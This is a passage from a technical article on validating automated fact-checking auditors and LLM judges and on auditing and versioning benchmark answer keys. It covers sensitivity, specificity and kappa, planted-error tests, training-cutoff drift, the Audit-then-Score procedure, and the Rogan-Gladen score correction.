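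A judge also needs a way to report that the record and the texts disagree. In an extra run of the RFC test, the researchers added this as a possible answer. Gemini gave it for 14 of the 24 faults missing from the record, so it may have been able to detect a conflict in many of the cases it had earlier passed without comment. Gemma gave it for 3 of these faults, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The judges almost never gave it for correct answers, so including the option adds few false alarms.

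The same idea works for answer keys. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding models' training cutoffs, uses a judge to rate each answer's factual accuracy separately from its match with the reference, but only the match counts toward the score. An auditor could keep both ratings and have a person review the answers where they disagree. The judge will sometimes be right, since many keys contain the expired answers that Jiang and colleagues found.

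Any of these changes can add false alarms, so auditors should count false alarms as well as the faults caught. Suppose a record shows no replacement for 1,000 cited documents, but 20 of them have been replaced and another 200 have updates like those in the decoys. At the rates GPT-5.5 achieved from the texts alone, it would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 33 of the 200, so most of its flags would be wrong.

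A judge's reason for objecting also matters. When Gemini read only the texts, it objected to 22 of the 48 controls, all of which correctly cited the newer document, but it never called that document outdated. Counting every objection would have made Gemini look far worse at checking dates than it was.

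## Testing the auditor before trusting it

An auditor can have any of the faults described so far and still produce a believable score, so its developers need to measure how often its verdicts are right. Many developers skip this step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on measuring how uncertain language models are about their answers. Of these, 61 used software to judge which answers were correct, and only 14 of those compared the software's judgments with people's.

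Using an automated judge without first comparing it to human graders can change a study's conclusions. Ilia and Aziz used human grades to rank seven ways of measuring a model's confidence, then repeated the ranking with automated judges. For Qwen 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the method that ranked first under human grades ranked 1.5 on average with good judges, but about sixth with mediocre or bad ones.

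A careful validation has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of claims like those the auditor will check in use.
2. Have people label the claims without seeing the auditor's verdicts.
3. Compare the labels with the verdicts, separately for true and false claims.
4. Plant errors in correct text and see whether the auditor notices them.
5. Repeat the test on facts that changed after the auditor's training cutoff.

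### Drawing the sample

An auditor's accuracy can depend on the kind of claim it checks. Niwa and colleagues took the claims in their Japanese benchmark from models' answers to questions about misleading social media posts. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models they tested as checkers were less accurate on those than on supporting details. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 was more accurate on direct answers, at 70.7% to Sonnet 5's 67.0%. If errors in the direct answer matter most, the test sample needs enough direct answers to measure accuracy on them separately.

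The test also has to run the whole auditor, with its usual prompt and search. When Niwa and colleagues gave six models the exact passage that settled each claim, the models' macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each label) were within 0.08 of each other. When the models had to find that passage among up to ten pages, the spread grew to 0.25. Adding the original question and full answer to the prompt led one small model, LLM-jp-4, to label 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%.

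Some claims make the test too easy. A search may turn up a fact-checker's published verdict on the same claim, so Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites from their evidence. Claims that developers used while building the auditor are also unsuitable. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports results on 293 such claims, with the warning that these results do not estimate performance on unseen claims.

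### Labeling the claims

People who see the auditor's verdict first may be swayed by it. Reviewing only the claims the auditor rejects saves work, but it shows only how many rejections were right, not how many errors the auditor missed. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, has this limitation because its reviewers looked only at the steps that judges had flagged.

Labeling from scratch is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators, so 200 claims would cost $1,500. As a check, two more people relabeled 50 claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. But these two received the passage the original annotators had relied on, so the check doesn't show whether they would have found the same evidence themselves.

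Even experts can disagree about what counts as true. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence is needed to support the claim that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. Agreeing on rules for words like "most" before labeling should help. Huang and colleagues point out that experts also make plain mistakes.

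Existing fact-checking benchmarks are a cheaper source of labels, but many of their labels are doubtful. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each pairing a statement with a document that may or may not support it. They had four models check every example. Where a model disagreed with the label, three judge models assessed its reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 examples where the reasoning passed. The label was wrong in 117 of these and ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68.

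Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine fact-checking models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. This may be partly because the doubtful examples were ones where a strong general model had disagreed with the label, so similar models would usually lose points on them too. On the ambiguous set, OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 out of 100 and MiniCheck had 30.9, so removing those examples helped o1 more.

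Wrong or ambiguous labels made up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many examples and balanced the rest. They didn't review labels that all four models accepted, so some errors probably remain.

### Comparing verdicts with labels

Suppose people label 100 claims and find 90 true and 10 false. Auditor A accepts every claim. Auditor B accepts 81 of the true claims and rejects 8 of the false ones. A agrees with people on 90 claims and B on 89, so A scores higher on raw agreement even though it does no checking.

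Other measures separate the two:

- Sensitivity = true claims accepted / all true claims
- Specificity = false claims rejected / all false claims
- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2
- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the auditor and the people would agree if each kept their own share of "true" verdicts but assigned them at random. People call 90% of the claims true and A calls 100% true, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A's observed agreement is also 0.9, so its kappa is zero. B accepts 83 of the 100 claims, including two false ones. Its observed agreement is 0.89 and its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764, so its kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53.

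| Measure | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on the AVeriTeC sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*.

Kappa also depends on the share of claims that are false. If 50 of the 100 claims were false and B kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, but its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. Partly for this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge.

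The difference a judge measures between two target models' rates of false claims equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If one model makes false claims 10 percentage points more often than another, judge B will measure a gap of 7 points and judge A will measure none. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' claims.

Collot and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of choosing among three judges, each with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy.

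Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can still make different errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automated checkers on 11 datasets. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. A specialized model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the reverse figures and the same balanced accuracy. If 10% of a target model's claims were false, a checker with GPT-4 Turbo's rates would report that 34% were false, and one with exactly the reverse rates would report 49%. A validation should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, since correcting a score for the auditor's errors requires both.

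The ranking of target models is somewhat more reliable. When human labels showed that one model was significantly better than another, none of the five checkers found a significant difference in the opposite direction. But the checkers sometimes found differences that the human labels didn't support, or missed differences that the labels did support.

Specificity is hard to measure when few claims are false. If 10% of claims are false, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 false ones. If the auditor rejects 16 of those 20, its measured specificity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing the margin to 5.5 points takes 200 false claims, and finding them means labeling about 2,000 random claims at a cost of $15,000. Planting errors is a much cheaper way to get false claims.

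### Planting errors of increasing severity

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, start with a correct answer and generate versions with more and more errors. A good auditor should give each version a lower score than the one before. The experiments date from 2025. The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is version A0.
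2. A grammar-parsing program finds phrases that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and objects. It skips the subjects of sentences.
3. The program drops any phrase that shares a meaningful word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top portion, for example 80%.
5. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
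6. A language model replaces the facts in one group with believable wrong ones, which gives A1. It then changes another group in A1 to make A2, and continues to A4.

One question is who the United States won its independence from. The correct answer describes the Fourth of July holiday and mentions British rule. A1 moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, and A2 changes the year to 1781. A3 makes the holiday "an unofficial event". Only A4 answers the question wrongly, by replacing British rule with Spanish rule.

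To check the generated errors, a human expert also wrote A0–A4 versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the expert's version with the generated one at each level, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fit the intended level. They could also call both good or both bad. The team counted 85% of the 100 comparisons as ties, or 82.5% excluding A0.

The evaluators agreed with each other less than this suggests. The published counts imply that 66 of the 80 comparisons for A1–A4 were ties, but both evaluators called both versions good in only 32 of those. In the other 34, one evaluator preferred a version, more often the generated one (21 times, against 13 for the expert's). The evaluators made the same choice in 41 of the 80 comparisons (51%). Because both chose "both good" so often, they would be expected to agree 45% of the time by chance, so kappa is just 0.113.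 The test is reasonable evidence that the generated errors fit their levels about as well as this expert's did, but it doesn't compare them with mistakes that models make on their own.

Gharsallah and colleagues then generated versions of 100 answers from Natural Questions and scored them with three kinds of checker, all with access to the correct answer. A single judge gave each version a whole-number score from 1 to 5. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, split the texts into claims and compared them using GPT-4o mini. The team's own variant used an open-weight model to split the text and a small classifier to decide whether the claims matched.

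In the table, Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line as errors increase, and Kendall correlation measures how well they preserve the order. A perfect result is −1 for both.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Single judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Single judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
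| Single judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Single judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Single judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Claims (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims and classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims and classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

All three claim-based methods tracked the errors better than any of the single judges. Llama 3.3 70B did better as a claim splitter than as a judge, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference. When Llama split the claims, though, the classifier made the comparisons.

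The test particularly suits claim-based methods. It spreads the errors fairly evenly over the four levels, so the share of correct claims falls steadily, and those methods calculate something close to this share. RAGAS scores fell from about 1 to 0.2, roughly the share of facts left unchanged. A judge that based its scores mainly on the question might reasonably give A1, A2 and A3 similar scores in the independence example, and would do badly on this test. The results are good evidence that claim-based methods count errors better, but weaker evidence about which method best recognizes a wrong answer. They don't measure search ability, since every method was given the correct answer.

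An auditor also needs to leave correct text alone. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on seven kinds of edits meant to preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing a sentence or rewriting it with an equivalent negation. The scores from all six changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the most stable but had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts. A planted-error test should include harmless edits like these, because otherwise an auditor that flags every change will score well.

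### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

Planted errors can leave clues that let an auditor catch them without knowing the facts. In the independence example, A1 contradicts itself by saying that Congress adopted the Declaration on August 5 and had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". But models' own mistakes are often consistent with the surrounding text. An outdated answer can be especially hard to spot because it was once true and old web pages still support it.

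*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) shows that the type of error strongly affects detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with that of its source. The detectors raised no false alarms when the errors came from swapping answers between questions, but they wrongly flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, whose errors are much subtler. The paper presents this as a contrast between artificial and real errors. But Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify HaluEval as synthetic too, because its builders had a model generate the errors on purpose. The results are therefore better evidence that believable errors are harder to catch than crude ones, whether or not they were planted.

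Training on planted errors can still help detectors find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on invented errors in scientific peer reviews and tested them on 1,161 genuine reviews. The best detector found all 20 real errors, although with only 20 cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

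For facts that change, testers can plant errors that closely resemble real ones. They can find statements that used to be true in a record of past answers with start and end dates. For example, replacing the current minister's name with a former minister's produces the same mistake that an outdated model would make. The same statement with an as-of date from the former minister's term serves as a date control, which the auditor should accept.

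### Repeatability, correlation and reasons

Developers also cite other kinds of evidence for an auditor or benchmark, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Accuracy on claims like those in the sample | Mistakes that people share, and new kinds of claims |
| Planted errors | Whether the auditor notices particular kinds of error | How often it misses errors that models make on their own |
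| Correlation with other benchmarks | Whether it ranks target models in a familiar order | Wrong or outdated verdicts that affect all models similarly |
| Repeatability | How much scores vary by chance | Mistakes that it makes every time |
| Correct reasons | Whether it found the actual problem | Errors that it never flagged |

Repeatability is the easiest property to test, since it needs no labels. VeriScore does badly on this test because it often splits the same answer differently on a second run. Auditor A would pass perfectly because it accepts everything, so passing doesn't show that an auditor's verdicts are correct.

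Checking an auditor's reasons takes more work. For *Counsel*, people judged both whether a flagged step contained an error and whether the judge's criticism of it was sound. An auditor can reject a false claim for a bad reason, as the Tribunal did when it quoted a prank website. Counting that as a success would overstate how well the auditor will do on the next claim.

### Testing across the training cutoff

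An auditor that does well on old facts may do much worse on new ones. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's score fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on later ones. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, found a smaller drop in the model's accuracy, from 78% on questions from before November 2023 to 71% on later ones. Each group had only 70 questions, so this drop could be due to chance.

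Search can remove much of the gap in accuracy between older and newer claims. *CAAFC* (2026) tested a checker that gives Llama 3.3 70B retrieved evidence, using 196 claims published after the model's release. Its accuracy was about 91%, nearly the same as on older claims. The test doesn't show how the checker handles search results that mix old and new pages.

A claim's date is also a poor guide to whether the fact is new. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that a claim made after the cutoff can refer to an event from before it. Such claims make the auditor look more current than it is. It is better to select facts by the date they changed.

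Using the old and new versions of the same fact also keeps the difficulty similar. For an auditor with a training cutoff in early 2025, the Vietnamese reform gives four test claims:

| Claim | As-of date | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam has 34 provinces | December 1, 2026 | Accept |
| Vietnam has 63 provinces | December 1, 2026 | Reject |
| Vietnam has 34 provinces | June 1, 2025 | Reject |
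| Vietnam has 63 provinces | June 1, 2025 | Accept |

An auditor that relies on old knowledge will get the first two wrong, and one that accepts whatever is newest will get the last two wrong.

A validation from last year does not cover this year's changes, even if nobody has altered the auditor. Suppose the auditor accepted 90% of true claims in last year's test. This year, 15% of the true claims concern facts that have changed since its training cutoff, and it accepts only half of those, though still 90% of the rest. It will mark wrong half of the correct statements that an up-to-date target model makes about recent changes, yet its overall sensitivity falls by only six points, to 84% (0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50%). The validation report therefore needs to give the results for new facts separately.

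Some fact-checking benchmarks now supply new claims regularly. *VeriTaS* (2026), for example, groups its claims by quarter. In early 2026, better software began downloading many more of the images and videos attached to its claims, so a changed score may not mean that the auditor has changed. Rerunning last year's claims with their original as-of dates helps to separate changes in the auditor from changes in the claims. If the auditor's verdicts on those claims have shifted, the cause is probably a new model version or different search results. If they haven't, a lower score on the new claims suggests that the claims are the cause. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid, labeling 100 new claims each quarter would cost about $3,000 a year.

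## Correcting the answer key when the auditor disagrees with it

When an auditor disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong, and with strong models it often is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 apparent model errors on three sets of public physics questions. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grading software and four to the model.

An expert asked to settle the disagreement can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues measured how often experts make mistakes while building DeepFact-Bench, a set of 944 labeled sentences from research reports written by AI agents. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, received AI-written reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Working alone, the students were right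 on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims whose answers the researchers knew.

### How the hidden claims were made

Hidden *known-answer claims*, which Huang and colleagues call micro-golds, test whoever is doing the checking. To make false ones, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes they had seen AI agents make. For example, they changed the share of bacterial cells in typical soils that carry an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another case, they swapped the papers credited with two findings. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch.

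The true claims were narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one.

About a quarter of the claims each student checked had known answers. The students knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which ones. Afterwards, the researchers revealed which claims were tests, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the labels. This suggests that the labels are sound, although it is easier to agree that something is an error once someone has pointed it out.

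### What the 60.8% means

The test set contains 143 known-answer claims, of which 120 are planted errors and 23 are true. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would score 84%. The students got 87 right, or 60.8%.

The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they probably expected most claims to be true, as in an ordinary report. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported.

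Huang and colleagues discuss only the combined accuracy, but the counts limit what the separate results for true and false claims could be. If the students accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. Even if they rejected every true claim, they caught only 87, or 73%. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in their own fields.

This doesn't mean that 39% of the labels in an expert-made key are wrong. Suppose the students accepted 21 of the 23 true claims and caught 66 of the 120 errors. At those rates, they would be right about four times in five on ordinary sentences, with 27% of them unsupported.

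### Following one dispute

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called *Audit-then-Score*, in which an auditor can challenge the key before anyone computes its score. An *adjudicator*, either a person or another model, settles each dispute. (In the paper, the auditor is the "Challenger" and the adjudicator is the "Auditor".)

One sentence in DeepFact-Bench states that a study linked positive emotions to higher student engagement, with a correlation of 0.798, and found that negative emotions reduced participation. Suppose the answer key initially labels this sentence "supported" because the study does report that correlation.

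1. The auditor checks the sentence and labels it contradicted.
2. Because this differs from the key, the auditor submits its evidence. The study treated emotions about achievement as a single measure and did not separate positive from negative ones.
3. The adjudicator compares this argument with the one stored in the key. Both explain where the number came from, but only the auditor's explains what it measures, so the adjudicator accepts the challenge.
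4. The maintainer replaces the label and the stored argument, which creates a new version of the key. If the adjudicator had rejected the challenge, the old entry would have stayed.
5. Once all the disputes are settled, the maintainer scores the auditor against the new version.

The starting label is invented for this example, but the benchmark's final label is "contradictory", for the reason given in step 2.

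### Results over three rounds

The students' labels formed the first answer key. The students then acted as adjudicators in three rounds, each with a stronger auditor than the last. The first auditor was SmolAgents, a general research agent, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the document-reading checker described earlier.

| Round | Auditor | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
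|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Later rounds took less work because there were fewer disputes and each was quicker to settle. By the second round, settling a dispute took about 30% as long as labeling a claim from scratch. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work.

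The final accuracy of 90.9% is only seven points above the 84% that rejecting every claim would achieve, and the first round's accuracy is below 84%. The students could have improved simply by rejecting more claims. That is probably not the main explanation, because the final key still accepts nearly three-quarters of the claims that nobody tampered with. But the students could have reached 90.9% while accepting only 10 of the 23 true known-answer claims. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would show whether the students got better at telling them apart or just rejected more.

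Huang and colleagues also report how the students responded to the auditor on the known-answer claims. The percentages match the first round:

- On 22.4% of the claims (32), the student was wrong, the auditor was right, and the student accepted the correction.
- On 5.6% (8), the student stuck with a wrong answer although the auditor was right.
- On 13.3% (19), the student kept a right answer although the auditor was wrong.
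- On 2.8% (4), the auditor misled a student who had been right.

The students accepted 32 of 40 good corrections and rejected 19 of 23 bad ones. Alone, the students were right on 87 claims and the auditor on 104, while the revised key was right on 115. This is good evidence that people can judge a model's arguments critically. However, no students rechecked the claims without an auditor's help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

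Reviewing every dispute may not be necessary. The researchers replayed the rounds with only a random share of the disputes reviewed.

| Disputes reviewed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

After three rounds, reviewing three-quarters of the disputes gave only two fewer correct answers than reviewing all of them. The team also tried changing the key only when a model adjudicator agreed with the student. This raised accuracy by about two points in the second round but lowered it by less than one point in the third, so it made little difference.

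### Models as adjudicators

Huang and colleagues plan to have models settle most future disputes. To test this, they had each of the three auditors check the claims alone and then choose between its own verdicts and another auditor's. In every pairing, the chosen verdicts were more accurate on the known-answer claims than the original verdicts of the auditor under review. A weaker model reviewing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy, not the adjudicator's skill.

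The test provides less evidence about neutral adjudicators, because each model was judging a dispute in which it had taken part. All three auditors also used OpenAI models, and two used the same checking procedure, so they may have made the same mistakes.

### Whether the key drifts toward the models

If models propose changes to an answer key, and perhaps approve them too, their mistakes may gradually build up in the key. Similar models would then score higher than they should.

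The first-round counts allow a rough check if every verdict is treated as either supported or unsupported. The auditor was right on 104 of the 143 known-answer claims (72.7%). It would have matched the students' original labels on 80 claims (55.9%) and the revised labels on 116 (81.1%). The 116 matches include 20 claims on which the auditor and the revised label were both wrong.

The original key therefore underestimated the auditor's score by about 17 points, and the revised key overestimated it by about 8. Persuasion accounts for only four of the 20 errors that the student and the auditor shared. They had made the other 16 separately.

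A rise in scores after a revision is weak evidence that the new key is better. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to find doubtful labels in a test of word meanings. Independent experts then decided which labels to change, under a rule fixed in advance. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the model had not memorized the old labels. But the panel picked items where models disagreed with those labels, so models were likely to gain from any changes. The experts' independent decisions are a better reason to trust the new labels.

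Huang and colleagues propose several safeguards against drift:

- Each release has a version number and a change log, and scores always name the version.
- A new auditor can trigger a round of revisions only if it beats the current key on the known-answer claims.
- Maintainers keep monitoring accuracy on those claims.
- Experts re-audit the key once changes exceed 5% of the verdicts, or about 47 of the 944 claims.

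Because 84% of the known-answer claims used for monitoring are false, a key that drifted toward rejecting more claims could appear to improve. Using a more balanced set and reporting results separately for true and false claims would reveal this drift. The 143 claims are also in the published test set, so future auditors may have been trained on them. Maintainers will need new claims, and if those concern changing facts, their known answers will need expiry dates too.

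Hiding who wrote each argument could also help. When Huang and colleagues examined DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with the SciFact benchmark, experts compared the arguments from each without knowing which was which. The experts preferred DeepFact-Eval's argument in only four of the ten cases they could resolve.

Another option is to instruct a second reviewer to defend the key. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer key for 612 medical questions and flagged 136. The second reviewer re-examined every flag and overturned 11. The whole audit relied on models, though, so the second reviewer may have shared the first one's mistakes.

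### Errors that nobody disputes

Audit-then-Score can fix an error only if an auditor disagrees with the key. The first round corrected no labels on the 16 claims that the student and the first auditor both got wrong. Later auditors must have exposed some of these errors, since only 13 wrong labels remained in total after the third round.

Changing facts make shared errors more likely. If the key and the auditor's knowledge both date from 2024, they may agree on an outdated answer. Repeating the procedure that produced the key doesn't expose shared errors either. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found the same errors in both the program that generated the reference answers and the replay that checked them.

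Many audits check only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic language models, reviewed benchmark questions that at least one strong model had answered differently from the key. It acknowledges that this misses defects in questions where every model's answer matches the key.

*From Small to Large* partly addresses this by including 60 random questions on which all twelve tested models had matched the answer key. The auditor saw them mixed in with the others, without any model's answers. The published counts imply that at most six of the 60 received a confirmed flag. That is a much lower rate than among the questions no model solved, but it could still be as high as 10%.

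Most errors in an answer key may be in entries the auditor doesn't dispute. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of questions and the language models answering them to find suspicious labels. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. If the method flagged 200 questions in a benchmark of 10,000, these rates would mean 162 bad questions among those flagged and 294 among the rest. Maintainers should check a random sample of undisputed entries as well as the disputed ones.

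### Automated searches for defects

Some tools search a benchmark for defects without waiting for an auditor to challenge its answers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool designed for tasks where AI agents write and run programs. It gives a language model the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the software settings, and asks it to look for contradictions.

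In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had already reviewed, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file, but the reference solution used a different one. In another task, the instructions asked for chemical structures written as text, but the grading script looked for drug names.

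A second test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of the 24, while the best single model found 13. The audit cost less than $15.

It also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates from different models, and 272 did not match any of the experts' fixes. The researchers sorted through these in under an hour and considered 24 strong evidence of a contradiction. Those 24 pointed to five distinct problems. Most of the others concerned minor wording, defensible scientific choices or unproven complaints about grading.

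*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool used on a much larger scale. The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks at about $0.60 per task and flagged major problems in 8,819 tasks (25.7%).

That figure counts suspected defects. Reviewers checked 56 major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a major defect. But the sample came from 12 leading benchmarks and included none from the medical or safety groups, where the tool flagged more than 40% of tasks.

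Many of the problems are unclear instructions or faulty tests, not wrong answers. One clear factual error is in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. One question is about the kind of place a painting was made for, and the answer key lists a royal palace. The painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the correct choice is "religious institution".

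In another case, the tool flagged an answer key for accepting only an unofficial web page as a source when the instructions called for official ones, but a human reviewer rejected the finding. Because a reviewer can reject even a plausible finding, Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair.

These audits are not well suited to finding expired answers. BenchGuard compares parts of the benchmark with one another, so it can miss an outdated answer that appears consistently in all of them. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the auditor's standard tools search files, not the web. *From Small to Large* labels some answers "outdated", but its auditor is given only the question, the choices and the key, so it could easily miss a change after its training cutoff.

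### Logging corrections and updates

A maintainer may change an answer because the key was wrong or because the world changed, and the log needs to record which. The table shows one example of each, with illustrative discovery dates and reviewers.

| Log entry | Correction | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What kind of place was this Fra Angelico painting made for? | How many provinces does Vietnam have? |
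| Old answer | Royal palace | 63 |
| New answer | Religious institution | 34 |
| Reason | The old answer was never right | A reform reduced the number |
| When the new answer applies | All dates | From 2025-07-01 |
| What happens to the old answer | Removed from the key, kept in the log | Kept in the key, valid until 2025-07-01 |
| Evidence | History of the San Marco painting | Official text of the reform |
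| Problem found | 2026-05-04, by an automated audit | 2025-09-30, by a scheduled check |
| Decided by | Human reviewer | Human reviewer |
| Scores affected | All | Those with an as-of date of 2025-07-01 or later |

Confusing corrections with updates leads to grading mistakes. If the maintainer logged the Vietnamese change as a correction, a model that answered "63" in 2024 would lose credit for a correct answer. If they logged the painting as an update, the key would still wrongly accept "royal palace" for earlier dates. The discovery date also needs its own field, because it shows how long the key was out of date.

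Audit-then-Score does not by itself distinguish a verdict that was always wrong from one that has become outdated. Each DeepFact-Bench entry stores a claim, its context, a verdict and an argument, but not the period in which the verdict holds. An auditor could use newer evidence to win a dispute, and the old verdict would then count as a mistake even if it was correct when it was recorded.

The maintainer can log a revised estimate, such as the United Nations' new figure for India's 2023 population, as a correction that names both editions of the source. Anyone reviewing an earlier audit can then see that its verdict matched the best figures available at the time.

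The log should include rejected challenges and the reasons for rejecting them. Otherwise, the next auditor may raise the same objection and someone will have to settle it again. A rejected challenge may also turn out to be right when better evidence appears.

The log should also include mistakes in the audit itself. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records when its researchers discovered each fault, which results it affected and how the numbers changed. In one case, a program was supposed to change the labels on the answer choices, but the software that wrote the prompts did not apply the setting. Every supposedly altered TruthfulQA prompt was identical to the original, so the test could not measure the effect of changing the labels.

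Corrections also need to reach other benchmarks. Land points out that new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones, including the errors. The wrong answer about the Fra Angelico painting appears in all three versions of the MMMU-Pro question. If each entry has a permanent identifier, people who copied it can find the correction and apply it to their own key.

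## Computing and comparing scores over time

Even with a correct answer key, the share of claims an auditor accepts usually differs from the target model's accuracy, because the auditor rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones. If people have measured how often the auditor makes each kind of mistake, a short calculation can correct the score. Comparing scores from two dates is harder, since the key, the auditor and the questions may all have changed along with the target model.

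### Correcting a score for the auditor's mistakes

Let θ be the share of the target model's claims that are true, and p the share the auditor accepts. The accepted claims are a mixture of true claims that the auditor recognizes and false claims that it misses:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

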